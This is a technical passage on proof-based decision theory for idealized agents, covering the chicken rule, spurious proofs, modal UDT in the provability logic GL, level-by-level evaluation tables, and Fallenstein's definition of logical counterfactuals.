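Benson-Tilsen's corollary is that, if the designer knows only which actions and amounts are possible, the agent is guaranteed to do best only if every action's search list begins with ∞ or the highest possible amount. For the proof, suppose the action whose first amount is lowest starts below some possible amount y. Another action might yield y and would then dominate the first action. The agent would never take the first action, even if it yielded far more than y.

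That last step needs a possible amount higher than y, and there isn't always one. Suppose only 0, 5 and 10 are possible, and there are two actions, with ties going to the second. If the first list begins with 10 and the second with 5, the agent still always gets the most it can. It could wrongly prefer the first action only if that action yielded more than 5, and no action yields more than 10. So the corollary has minor exceptions when there are few possible amounts, but they give a designer little reason to use any other order.

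### Giving up self-knowledge

Benson-Tilsen was unhappy with the chicken rule because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge on purpose. He took his corollary as weak evidence that such sabotage may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs. The evidence is weak because the corollary only compares search orders for a single design.

The agent gives up less than the complaint suggests, because the chicken rule prevents PA from proving "A() = 1" but not from proving conditionals that begin with "A() = 1". Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compared the rule to the standard proof that no program can predict, for every program, whether it halts. In that proof, a program simulates its supposed predictor and does the opposite of what it predicts.

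The agent needs those conditionals. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent playing against a copy of itself can prove "if I cooperate, so does the other player" without proving that it will cooperate. Nesov suggested that for an agent to control an event may mean that the event is unpredictable in itself but predictable given the agent's action.

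Nesov also tried to extend the rule to other programs. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. An agent that knows the prediction gains by taking both boxes, so the predictor has to leave the large box empty. Nesov proposed that the predictor should fill the box only if it proves that the agent takes one box, and that the agent should take both boxes if it can prove, within a fixed number of steps, that the predictor has filled the box. This would keep the prediction out of the agent's early reasoning, and the two might then cooperate. He left the proof as an open problem. When Wei Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, Nesov replied that he was not proposing a complete decision algorithm in the post.

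Benson-Tilsen also worried that an agent able to rewrite itself might delete the rule, but he left the question open. The rule never fires, but PA cannot prove this, so an agent that reasons in PA could not use it to justify the deletion. It might still find other grounds. An agent protected by its search order has no separate rule to delete, although it could still reorder its lists.

### Two agents that check their actions in different orders

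The order in which A checks its actions for refutations matters when two agents meet, even though A never finds a refutation. Suppose that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma and are identical, except that A first checks whether PA refutes defecting and B first checks whether PA refutes cooperating. Defecting against a cooperator yields 5, the highest amount, and cooperating against a defector yields 0, the lowest.

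If PA were inconsistent, it would refute every action, and each agent would take whichever action it checks first. A would defect and get 5, and B would cooperate and get 0. PA can prove all of this. If PA also proved "if A defects, A gets 1", it could combine the two results to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. So 5 is the only payoff PA could prove for A's defecting, and likewise 0 for B's cooperating.

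B therefore never cooperates, because cooperating can never look better to it than defecting. If A had a theorem for each of its actions, it would defect for the promised 5, but it would actually get 5 only if B cooperated. Since B doesn't, A must lack at least one of the theorems, and it gives up.

This example shows how easily the agent can lose its ability to recognize its own copies. A harmless-looking change to a part of the code that never produces an action is enough, because proofs in PA must allow for the case in which the rule fires. That can also distort the apparent outcome of an action the agent doesn't take. The example doesn't refute Slepnev, who claimed only that his proof carries over to players with identical code.

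### Facts that go along with the action

Another objection is that an agent might learn about its choice indirectly. For example, an agent might always picture a number just before choosing it. Brain scans might show that it will picture five, without first showing that it takes the five. Since it would picture ten if it took the ten, supposing that it takes the ten leads to a contradiction, from which any amount can be proved. A perfect predictor could cause the same problem, since its prediction might be proved before the agent's action is. The chicken rule covers only proofs about the action, so it seems to miss both cases.

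For an agent with an oracle, the objection fails as it stands. If PA, with the scan results as extra axioms, proves that the agent pictures only five and that taking the ten would mean picturing ten, then it also proves that the agent doesn't take the ten. The oracle reports every provable sentence, however indirect its proof, and the agent takes the ten. The scans would have been wrong, so no accurate set of axioms can contain such a result about this agent. An agent with a limited search is more vulnerable because it might find the spurious amount before the refutation.

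A more general form of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that the rule avoids one kind of contradiction but doesn't define what a counterfactual is. Slepnev himself wrote that nobody could say exactly what distinguishes a silly counterfactual from a serious one. The rule also has to be part of the agent's code. A comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* noted that it is unclear how to get the same effect from outside, where one cannot change the agent. An observer who asks about somebody else's program therefore needs another method.

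### Amounts that are real numbers

Slepnev's agent has to decide which of the amounts it has found is the highest. This is easy for whole numbers and fractions. For real numbers, *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that there is no general way to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same number, even with an oracle. The order of two described numbers may even depend on what A returns.

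The proposed repair uses lower bounds. The agent spends t steps collecting theorems of the form "A() = a → U() ≥ u", where u is a fraction, and then takes the action with the highest u. It needs neither an oracle nor a chicken rule. In Newcomb's problem, if t is large enough, the agent finds "A() = 1 → U() ≥ 1,000,000". The action it takes must then have a proven bound of at least 1,000,000, and since PA is sound, that action yields at least that much. Only taking one box does, so the agent takes one box. Spurious bounds do no harm, because the agent ignores low ones, and PA can't prove one that is too high, since the agent would act on it and make it false.

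A commenter wanted to replace the time limit with upper and lower bounds on each action's payoff, with the agent acting once the ranges no longer overlap. This would allow spurious proofs again. If PA quickly proved "A() ≠ 1", the agent could conclude that taking one box brings exactly 0 and taking both exactly 1,000, and would take both. The chicken rule would block such proofs, so a designer can accept either the rule or an arbitrary time limit.

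Dropping the limit from the lower-bound agent doesn't work. Suppose the agent looks through all theorems of this form and returns an error if there is no highest u. If PA proved that the agent returns an error, PA would also prove that the agent takes none of the actions. Every bound would then be provable, so there would be no highest u and the agent would return an error. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent returns an error.

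### Versions without an oracle

An ordinary program that halts can't keep its action unprovable forever, but it only has to keep PA from refuting an action before it decides. Nesov showed how to do this when the programmer knows a length L within which the natural theorems about every action have proofs. The agent first searches all proofs up to a length slightly greater than 2L, and takes any action that one of them refutes. If PA is sound, the search finds no refutation. This rules out a spurious theorem with a proof no longer than L, because combining it with the natural theorem about the same action would give a refutation short enough for the search to find.

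The programmer has to know L in advance. A commenter, endoself, noted that a longer check changes the agent's code and might lengthen the natural proofs, and Nesov agreed. The programmer therefore needs an L that remains an upper bound even after the check is lengthened to match it.

The agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* finds the length for itself:

1. It searches until it has a theorem "A() = a → U() = u" for every action a. Let L be the length of the longest proof it has found.
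2. It looks for a refutation of any action among proofs shorter than 10^L, and takes the action if it finds one.
3. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest u.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose step 1 produced the spurious theorem that taking ten pays 0. A proof has to state what it proves, so L is probably at least the length of U's code. A search up to 10^L is then easily long enough to find the natural proof that taking ten pays 10, and to combine the two results into a proof that the agent does not take the ten. The agent would then take the ten, contradicting that proof, so if PA is sound, it cannot have proved the spurious theorem. In Nesov's description, the agent accepts the first argument it finds about an action and then actively defends it against close competitors.

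A reader asked why the limit should grow so fast, since L + 1 seems enough to catch a spurious theorem that PA derives by first refuting the action. L + 1 probably is enough in practice, but it would allow two rival theorems with proofs of almost the same length, such as L and L + 10, and then the shorter proof would be no more natural than the longer one. The larger limit forces a wide gap between the two lengths and makes it easier to prove things about the agent.

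Even 10^L fails if the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the natural one. The long calculation that cousin_it added to U, in the example of a proof searcher that goes wrong by accident, lengthens the natural proof in this way. The guarantee also depends on how the programmer wrote U, so rewriting U as an equivalent program may break it. Slepnev had raised a similar objection to the suggestion that one could recognize spurious conditionals by proof length alone. He replied that one can tamper with the proof system to make some proofs longer than others, which brings back the Löbian trap.

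*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023) independently introduced the chicken rule more than a decade after Nesov, calling it "Rosser's trick" after a method from mathematical logic. Its agent considers each action in turn, searching PA proofs in order of length. If it finds a refutation of the current action, it takes that action immediately. If it finds an amount, it stores the amount, finishes checking proofs of that length, and moves on to the next action. Once it has an amount for every action, it takes the action with the best amount. The search may never end unless PA can prove an amount for each action.

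Assuming only that PA is consistent, this design guarantees that if the shortest proof of an amount for an action has length n, PA has no refutation of that action of length n or less. The agent runs without an oracle, so if it ever took an action because it had found a refutation of it, PA could also prove that the agent takes the action, and PA would be inconsistent. The guarantee excludes spurious amounts that PA derives by first refuting the action, but it doesn't exclude every other way of proving a misleading conditional. The agent can widen the margin by continuing to search for refutations up to, for example, length n + 100.

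The post also includes a joking version of the chicken rule for people, which is to immediately do anything you conclude you would definitely not do. It advises readers to settle on a set of acceptable options first, because anyone who concludes that they would never scream in public would have to scream. The chicken rule is harmless only as long as the agent's reasoning is sound, and an agent that makes a mistake in its proofs may immediately do what it has just ruled out.

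## Writing the agent and the universe as logical formulas

Programs that refer to each other are awkward to reason about because proofs about them have to deal with source code, encodings and sometimes the lengths of other proofs. Most of the arguments so far, however, used only facts about which sentences PA proves. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) therefore replaced programs with formulas of a small logic of provability. These formulas describe players of the prisoner's dilemma who cooperate or defect depending on what PA proves about the opponent. Slepnev then proposed treating his UDT agent the same way, and Fallenstein worked out the general definitions. One can then calculate an agent's action by hand, even if the program version of the agent would need an oracle.

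### The logic GL

The logic takes its name, GL, from Gödel and Löb. It is ordinary propositional logic with the box added. Its formulas consist of variables such as p and q, the contradiction ⊥, the trivially true sentence ⊤, the usual connectives, and □. GL has three kinds of axiom, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

- every tautology of propositional logic, including those with boxes in them
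- □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y)
- □(□X → X) → □X

The last axiom is the internal form of Löb's theorem. The two inference rules let us infer Y from X and X → Y, and □X from X when X is a theorem. Löb's third condition, □X → □□X, follows from these axioms and rules.

The oracle agents depend on the fact that PA, if consistent, cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable. In GL this is the theorem □¬□X → □⊥, which follows from the axioms in a few lines without arithmetic.

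We translate a GL formula into arithmetic by replacing each variable with a sentence of arithmetic and each □ with "PA proves". PA proves every such translation of a theorem of GL. In 1976 the logician Robert Solovay proved the much harder converse: if PA proves every translation of a formula, then GL proves the formula. A formula without variables has only one translation, so GL proves it exactly when PA proves that translation. GL has the advantage that a computer can always decide whether a formula is one of its theorems, which no computer can do for arithmetic as a whole.

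### Agents and universes

An agent with m possible actions becomes a list of formulas without variables, A1, ..., Am, where Ai means "the agent takes action i". Likewise, a universe with n possible outcomes becomes a list U1, ..., Un, where Uj means "the j-th best outcome occurs". For each list, GL must prove that exactly one formula is true.

The list (⊤, ⊥) is an agent that provably takes action 1. The agent (¬□⊥, □⊥) takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. PA is consistent, so this agent also takes action 1, but PA cannot prove that it does. GL proves that exactly one of the two formulas is true, but not which one. The program version needed an oracle to make a fixed choice that PA cannot prove.

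A *decision problem* is a universe with slots for an agent. It consists of formulas P1, ..., Pn containing variables a1, ..., am, which one fills in with the formulas of whatever agent faces the problem. In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the five and action 2 taking the ten. The better outcome is then ten dollars, and the problem is:

P1(a1, a2) = a2

P2(a1, a2) = a1

In GL, Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem differs from the five-and-ten problem only in the numbering of the actions. If action 1 is taking only the large box, the formula for getting the million is a1 and the formula for getting the thousand is a2. The predictor needs no separate formula, because a prediction that comes from running the agent is represented by the same formula as the action.

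A *decision theory* consists of formulas T1, ..., Tm containing variables u1, ..., un that stand for a universe. It represents a general method of choosing, and becomes a particular agent when the formulas of a particular universe are substituted for the variables. Unlike the variables in a decision problem, these may appear only inside boxes, so the agent's choice may depend on whether PA *proves* that outcome 1 occurs, but not directly on whether it does.

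The restriction has a counterpart in programs, where the universe runs the agent, so an agent that ran the universe in turn would never finish. In logic, the same mistake produces a contradiction. Suppose that outcome 1 occurs exactly when the agent takes action 1, and that the agent takes action 1 exactly when outcome 1 does not occur. Then A1 is equivalent to ¬A1, and no such formula exists. If the agent instead takes action 1 exactly when PA does not *prove* that outcome 1 occurs, then A1 is equivalent to ¬□A1, the statement that A1 is unprovable in PA. Such a formula does exist and is known as the Gödel sentence.

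### Why every pairing has exactly one result

When a decision theory T is applied to a decision problem P, the agent and the universe are each defined in terms of the other. The agent's formulas must satisfy Ai ↔ Ti(U1, ..., Un), and the universe's must satisfy Uj ↔ Pj(A1, ..., Am). Substituting the second into the first gives equivalences with the agent's formulas on both sides. On the right-hand side they are all inside boxes, because the universe's formulas appear in T only inside boxes.

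The *fixed-point theorem*, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, solves such equations. Let φ(p) be a formula in which p appears only inside boxes. Then there is a formula B, without p, such that GL proves B ↔ φ(B). Any other solution is provably equivalent to B. A version for several formulas at once covers agents with several actions.

For φ(p) = ¬□p, the solution is ¬□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA. For φ(p) = □p, the solution is ⊤, which answers Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. When p occurs outside a box, a solution may not exist or may not be unique. For example, p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and every formula solves p ↔ p.

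Each pair of a decision theory and a decision problem determines one agent and one universe, up to provable equivalence. In GL, we can also replace any part of a formula with a provably equivalent formula, even inside boxes, so it doesn't matter which solution we write down. Barasz and colleagues noted a practical benefit of this, which is that two of their players can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

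Because of the same property, GL cannot express some programs. One is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of its own source code. It can treat two provably equivalent opponents differently if their code differs, which no formula of this kind can do. For the same reason, GL cannot express a universe that pays $100 for having exactly the source code of A.

However, provable equivalence is stricter than taking the same action. The agents (⊤, ⊥) and (¬□⊥, □⊥) both take action 1, but □A1 is true for the first and false for the second. A decision problem that contains □a1 can therefore give one a better outcome than the other.

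### Modal UDT

*Modal UDT* is the best-first agent of Soares and Fallenstein, written in GL:

```
for each outcome j, from best to worst:
    for each action i, in order:
        if □(Ai → Uj):
            take action i
take the default action
```

We can express the agent as formulas by specifying when the search stops at each action. The agent takes action i if some check □(Ai → Uj) succeeds and all earlier checks fail. It also takes the default action if every check fails. The search always ends in exactly one way, so GL proves that the agent takes exactly one action. The checks refer to the agent's own action and the outcome only inside a box, so the fixed-point theorem applies.

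For two actions and two outcomes, the search makes at most four checks. Which checks succeed depends on what PA proves about an agent whose definition contains the same four checks.

### Evaluating a formula level by level

A simple procedure answers such questions for any formula without variables. It assigns the formula a truth value at each *level* 0, 1, 2, and so on:

- ⊥ is false at every level.
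- The connectives work as usual within a level.
- □X holds at a level if X holds at all lower levels.

There is nothing below level 0, so every formula that begins with a box holds there, even □⊥. At level 1, □⊥ fails because ⊥ is false at level 0. The first few boxes come out as follows:

| Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
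| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |

A formula without variables is *provable* if it holds at every level, and *true* if it holds at all high enough levels. "PA is consistent" fails only at level 0, so it is true but not provable, as Gödel's theorem requires.

Every such formula eventually settles on one truth value. If X holds at every level, so does □X, and if X fails at some level, □X fails at every level above it. The connectives only combine values that have already settled. □X settles on "true" exactly when X holds at every level, which is when PA proves X, so its settled value is the right one.

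The procedure is a special case of the possible-worlds models that logicians use for GL, in which □X holds at a world if X holds at every world accessible from it. Formulas with variables require branching trees of worlds, but a single chain is enough for formulas without them. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses the same chain to show that a modal agent's behaviour eventually becomes constant, whatever its opponent does at each level. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, calls formulas without variables "letterless sentences". One of the oldest results about them is that each is equivalent to a combination of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on, joined by ordinary connectives.

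How high a level one has to reach depends on the formula. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of players called WaitFairBot. Each has a number K, defects at every level up to K, and only then considers cooperating. They state that any modal agent that defects against an unconditional defector will fail to cooperate with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. The agent's behaviour has already settled by the time WaitFairBot considers cooperating.

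Löb's theorem becomes an ordinary induction in this setting. Suppose that □X → X holds at every level. At level 0, □X holds automatically, so X holds. At level 1, □X holds because X holds at the only lower level, so X holds again. Repeating this step shows that X holds at every level, which makes X provable.

The fixed-point theorem holds because, if p appears in φ(p) only inside boxes, the value of φ(p) at a given level depends only on the values of p at lower levels. We can therefore fill in p from the bottom up, with no choice at any step. To find an agent's action, we fill in a table row by row and read off the action it settles on. Arbital's *Modal combat* gives the corresponding rule for the prisoner's dilemma, under which a player cooperates if the solution is true, whether or not it is provable.

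### What the levels describe

The low levels correspond to certain nonstandard models of PA, even though PA doesn't actually prove ⊥. A *model* of PA is any collection of "numbers" that satisfies the axioms. The ordinary natural numbers form the standard model, and nonstandard models also contain extra numbers that are larger than all the ordinary ones. PA proves exactly the sentences that are true in every model. Since PA doesn't prove its own consistency, "PA is inconsistent" must be true in some models. In such a model, one of the extra numbers meets the arithmetical definition of a proof of ⊥, although it doesn't encode an actual finite proof.

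Level 0 describes these models, in which every sentence counts as provable and so every box is true. Level 1 describes the models in which PA is consistent but "PA proves that PA is inconsistent" is true, and the higher levels continue in this way. None of □⊥, □□⊥ and so on is true in the standard model, so it lies above all the numbered levels. This is why the value a formula settles on is its real truth value.

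An oracle answers according to the standard model, so the agent's actual action is the one it takes at high levels. The low levels still affect the decision, because PA can prove only statements that also hold in nonstandard models.

### The two agents on the five-and-ten problem

If modal UDT tries "take five" first in the five-and-ten problem, it checks whether taking the five provably yields ten dollars, then whether taking the ten does.

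| Level | □(five → $10) | □(ten → $10) | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | holds | holds | five | $5 |
| 1 | fails | holds | ten | $10 |
| 2 | fails | holds | ten | $10 |
| every higher level | fails | holds | ten | $10 |

At level 0 every check succeeds, so the agent takes the action it tries first, which is the five, and gets five dollars. "If the agent takes the five, it gets ten dollars" is therefore false at level 0, so the first check fails at every higher level. The second check succeeds at every level, because taking the ten always brings ten dollars. So the agent really takes the ten, but PA doesn't prove that it does, because "the agent takes the ten" is false at level 0.

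The misled agent from Benson-Tilsen's derivation compares the first amount it can prove for each action. That amount is 5 for taking the five and 0 for taking the ten.

| Level | □(five → $5) | □(ten → $0) | Amounts kept | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | holds | holds | 5 for five, 0 for ten | five |
| 1 | holds | holds | 5 for five, 0 for ten | five |
| 2 | holds | holds | 5 for five, 0 for ten | five |
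| every higher level | holds | holds | 5 for five, 0 for ten | five |

At level 0 this agent also takes the five. The conditional it relied on, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing", is true at level 0 because the agent doesn't take the ten there. The check therefore succeeds again at level 1, and the agent takes the five again. The same reasoning applies at each later level, so "the agent takes the five" holds at every level and PA proves it. The table gives the same argument as the nine-line derivation, with induction over levels in place of Löb's theorem.

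### How best-first search does the chicken rule's work

Both agents take the five at level 0. They differ at level 1 because modal UDT's first success commits it to a claim about the action it takes, and the outcome of that action contradicts the claim. The misled agent commits itself to a false claim about the action it doesn't take, and nothing at level 0 contradicts that claim.

Simplifying the definitions makes the difference exact. For modal UDT the second check always succeeds, so the agent takes the five exactly when the first check succeeds, which means PA proves A1 → U1. Here U1 is the same as A2, and the agent never takes both actions, so A1 → U1 is equivalent to ¬A1. The misled agent takes the five exactly when PA proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing". An agent that takes the ten always gets something, so this conditional is equivalent to "the agent does not take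 the ten", and so to A1.

- Modal UDT: A1 ↔ □¬A1
- The misled agent: A1 ↔ □A1

Modal UDT takes the five if PA proves that it won't, which is the chicken rule for that action. The solution of this equation is □⊥, so modal UDT would take the five only if PA were inconsistent. The misled agent takes the five if PA proves that it will. The solution of this equation is ⊤, so it takes the five.

The protection extends to other problems. Suppose PA proves that modal UDT doesn't take action i. Then PA also proves that action i brings outcome 1, the best outcome, because a false assumption implies anything. The search must therefore stop in its first round, at action i or an earlier action. If PA is sound, it can't stop at i, because the agent would then take an action that PA has proved it doesn't take. So it stops at an earlier action that PA has proved brings outcome 1. The agent takes that action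 and gets that outcome, so the proof is not spurious.

PA can therefore refute an action only when the agent gets the best outcome anyway. For example, if modal UDT tries "take ten" first, its first check succeeds at every level, so PA proves that it takes the ten and refutes taking the five. The agent loses nothing, but PA now proves that taking the five leads to every outcome, including ones it would never bring about. With an explicit chicken rule, PA would refute neither action.

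Adding an impossible outcome, ⊥, to the top of the list recovers the explicit rule. "Action i brings ⊥" is the same as "the agent doesn't take action i", so in the first round of its search the agent looks only for refuted actions and takes the first one it finds. This is Benson-Tilsen's trick of starting every list with ∞. With "take ten" first, the modified agent takes the ten at level 0, the five at level 1, and the ten at every level from 2 up. Each action occurs at some level, so PA refutes neither.

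### A predictor that relies on proofs

Levels are also useful when the universe's formula contains the provability operator □. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts the million in the large box exactly when PA proves that the agent takes only that box. It doesn't run the agent, so all four combinations of action and prediction are possible, with outcomes of $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 from best to worst. In this example, modal UDT tries taking one box first.

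| Level | First check to succeed | Action | Large box | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box → $1,001,000 | one box | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | both → $1,001,000 | both | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | both → $1,001,000 | both | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | one box → $1,000,000 | one box | empty | $0 |
| 4 and above | none | default | empty | $0 or $1,000 |

By level 4, each action has led to two different outcomes at lower levels, so PA proves no outcome for either, and the agent takes its default action. The large box is empty whatever the default is, because the agent took both boxes at levels 1 and 2, so PA cannot prove that it takes only one. PA refutes neither action, and the agent does not act on a spurious proof.

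The order in which the agent considers the actions also matters. If it considers taking both boxes first, the same calculation shows that it takes only the large box and gets nothing at every level from 2 up. At those levels, "if the agent takes one box, it gets $0" is the only conditional about either action that PA proves, so the agent acts on it. Modal UDT looks for a proof of one particular outcome, so it cannot use a lower bound such as the $1,000 that taking both boxes would seem to guarantee.

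Such cases are easy to get wrong by hand. Barasz and colleagues had checked their results with a program that evaluates GL formulas, which Fallenstein and Soares later extended to modal UDT. For the predictor that relies on proofs, the program's output was that the agent takes its default action. This contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked that proof, they found a mistake.

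## Defining what an action leads to, for any agent

Modal UDT compares its own actions while it is deciding. An outsider judging another agent's choice has to compare that agent's actions, even though the agent may never have compared anything itself. Fallenstein noted in *Third-person counterfactuals* that one can try to use a solution to either task to solve the other. Someone with a good method for judging any agent from outside could write an agent that applies the method to itself, and someone with an agent that compares its own actions well could try the same comparison on other agents. Soares tried the second approach, and it fails on a very simple agent.

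### Soares's GlobalUDT

Decision theorists usually ask which procedure an agent should run. In *A different angle on UDT*, Soares asked for something more general: a function that takes a description of a universe and a description of an agent, and finds the best action available to that agent, whatever algorithm the agent uses. An agent could then choose well by applying the function to itself and its model of the world. His function, GlobalUDT, is the familiar best-first search with the agent as a second input:

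```
def GlobalUDT(U, A):
    for o in outcomes:        # from best to worst
        for a in actions:
            if PA proves "A() = a → U() = o":
                return a
    return default_action
```

Soares's version returns a strategy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. When there is nothing to observe, a strategy is just an action.

The ordinary proof-based agent is a special case. If an agent called UDT returns GlobalUDT(U, UDT), using a quine to refer to its own code, it runs exactly the search that Soares and Fallenstein described. According to Soares, GlobalUDT always finds the best action for this agent. Spurious proofs do no harm, because only if the agent gets the best outcome anyway can PA prove that it won't take a particular action.

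Another reason GlobalUDT never recommends that UDT act differently is that, by construction, it recommends whatever UDT returns. If UDT chooses badly because PA is too weak to prove what its actions lead to, GlobalUDT recommends the same bad choice. Soares's "always" therefore holds only if PA can prove the relevant outcomes.

Other agents are a better test. Soares's example has three actions, Hi, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1. The agent is a one-line program that returns Low. PA proves "A() = Low", so it refutes the other two actions, and both of these are theorems:

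- A() = Hi → U() = 3
- A() = Med → U() = 3

GlobalUDT starts with the best outcome, 3, and returns whichever of Hi and Med comes first in its list of actions. If that is Med, it recommends Med because of a theorem that Med leads to 3, when Med actually leads to 2. If it is Hi, the recommendation is right, but only because of the order of the list. In both cases GlobalUDT fails silently, returning an ordinary action with no sign that the comparison was meaningless.

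A stronger proof system makes matters worse. Soares remarked that a version of GlobalUDT based on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, would recommend bad strategies to a UDT agent based on PA. Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem tries "take five" first. It takes the ten, but PA cannot prove this, because the agent would take the five if PA were inconsistent. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that the agent takes the ten. ZFC then proves "If the agent takes the five, it gets ten dollars", so a GlobalUDT that tries "take five" first recommends the five to an agent that has correctly taken the ten.

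This is awkward for an outside observer, who usually knows more than the agent could prove. An observer who wants to use proofs has to restrict them to a system that cannot settle which action the agent takes, and needs a way to detect when the system does settle it.

### The definition

Fallenstein asked only what *would have happened* if the agent had chosen a different action. Anyone who can answer this for every action can also say which action was best. But besides giving a right or wrong answer, one could also reply that there is no way to tell.

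The agent and the universe are again lists of formulas, (A1, ..., Am) and (U1, ..., Un). Action i *leads to* outcome j if both of these conditions hold:

1. GL proves Ai → Uj.
2. GL does not prove ¬Ai.

The first condition is the test that modal UDT applies to its own actions. The second discards the result if GL refutes the action, since the first condition would then hold for every outcome. The second condition serves the same purpose as the chicken rule without changing the agent's code, because the observer checks whether PA refutes the action and gives no answer if it does.

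Both conditions are easy to restate in levels, because GL proves a formula without variables exactly when the formula holds at every level. Action i leads to outcome j if

- action i holds at some level, and
- outcome j holds at every level at which action i holds.

To find out what an action leads to, one fills in the table of levels, picks out the rows where the agent takes that action, and reads off the outcomes. The table is infinite, but its entries stop changing after some level, so this takes a finite amount of work.

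The restatement also clarifies what kind of counterfactual this is, because its levels stand for different models of PA. The agent may act differently in different models because the models differ in which statements about what PA proves are true. Fallenstein describes the models as the "impossible possible worlds" in which we evaluate actions. To find out what taking the five would have led to, we look at the models in which the agent takes it. These worlds are impossible because the agent's real action is a fixed mathematical fact, which is false in any model where the agent does something else. The axioms of PA determine which models to consider, so nobody has to choose them.

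With at least two possible outcomes, every action falls into one of three cases. Suppose GL proves two different outcomes for the same action. The universe returns only one outcome, so GL also refutes the action, and then proves all the other outcomes for it as well. The number of outcomes that provably follow from an action is therefore one, all or none:

- **One outcome follows.** The action leads to that outcome. It holds at some level, and the outcome is the same at every level where it holds.
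- **Every outcome follows.** GL refutes the action, so it holds at no level. Fallenstein's name for this is "not enough counterfactuals", and the term *missing counterfactuals* means the same.
- **No outcome follows.** The action holds at two or more levels, with different outcomes. These are *ambiguous counterfactuals*.

In the second and third cases, the definition returns an error instead of an outcome, because missing counterfactuals leave no model to examine and ambiguous ones leave several models with different outcomes.

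### An action with a definite outcome, and actions with none

In the five-and-ten problem, the definition gives definite answers for modal UDT if the agent tries "take five" first. The agent then takes the five at level 0 and the ten at every higher level, so taking the five leads to five dollars and taking the ten leads to ten dollars. The answer about the five comes only from level 0, which is an odd basis for it because PA counts as inconsistent there. The answer is still correct in this problem because the payment depends only on the action, so the payment for each action is the same at every level.

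For Soares's agent, the formulas for Hi, Med and Low are (⊥, ⊥, ⊤). The agent takes Low at every level, so Low leads to a payoff of 1. It never takes Hi or Med at any level, so the counterfactuals for both are missing. GlobalUDT recommended Med, but Fallenstein's definition does not determine what Med leads to.

The definition is this cautious because it takes the universe as formulas with the agent already filled in. Anyone who reads the program for U can see where the agent goes, and so can see that Hi pays 3, but the formulas don't mark that place. In Fallenstein's example, one of the universe's formulas is ⊤ ∧ (⊥ ∨ ¬⊤). Some of these symbols may have come from the agent and others from the universe, and nobody can tell which from the formula.

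Comparing two universes shows that information has been lost. The first is Soares's, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The second pays 1 whatever the agent does. Once the always-Low agent is in place, the formulas for the payoffs 3, 2 and 1 are (⊥, ⊥, ⊤) in both universes. Hi should lead to 3 in the first and 1 in the second, but the definition has the same input in both. Any method that uses only this input must get at least one of them wrong or give no answer.

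Keeping the slot visible would help here, but it doesn't always determine a single answer. In the discussion under *A different angle on UDT*, Soares described a scenario in which the constant program appears under two names. Supposing that this program returns Hi could mean changing what the first name refers to, what the second refers to, or both, and each change gives a different result. Soares did not think any of them was objectively correct. He wrote that, intuitively, a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals should identify Hi as the best choice for the always-Low agent, but he was not convinced that this is possible or even meaningful without a better account of what an agent is and how it is embedded in its universe. Fallenstein was slightly more hopeful about the real world, which has much more structure than a list of formulas, but agreed that the question has no good answer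 in this form.

Counterfactuals can also be missing for agents that respond to their surroundings. Barasz and colleagues studied a player of the prisoner's dilemma called FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, PA proves by Löb's theorem that both cooperate. Because PA proves that FairBot does not defect, the definition gives no answer to whether the copy would have retaliated if FairBot had defected, even though FairBot is designed to respond to what its opponent does. The physical counterfactual does have an answer. If somebody replaced FairBot with a program that always defects, the copy would defect too, because PA is sound and so cannot prove that the program cooperates.

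Whenever PA proves what an agent does, the definition can give an answer only about that action. It can give one about the alternatives only if the agent's choice depends on a fact that PA cannot prove.

### A universe that rewards one action if PA is consistent

For ambiguous counterfactuals, Fallenstein suggested a universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. There are two outcomes, the reward (outcome 1) and no reward (outcome 2):

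P1(a1, a2) = (a1 ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (a2 ∧ □⊥)

P2(a1, a2) = (a1 ∧ □⊥) ∨ (a2 ∧ ¬□⊥)

PA is consistent, so action 1 earns the reward, but PA cannot prove its own consistency. In a brief account of the example, Fallenstein concludes that modal UDT therefore finds no proof of an outcome for any action and takes its default, which could be the bad action 2.

Working through the levels gives a different result. If modal UDT tries action 1 first, it runs four checks in this order: action 1 brings the reward, action 2 brings the reward, action 1 brings no reward, action 2 brings no reward.

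| Level | First check to succeed | Action | Is PA consistent at this level? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 → reward | 1 | no | no reward |
| 1 | action 2 → reward | 2 | yes | no reward |
| 2 | action 1 → no reward | 1 | yes | reward |
| 3 and above | action 2 → no reward | 2 | yes | no reward |

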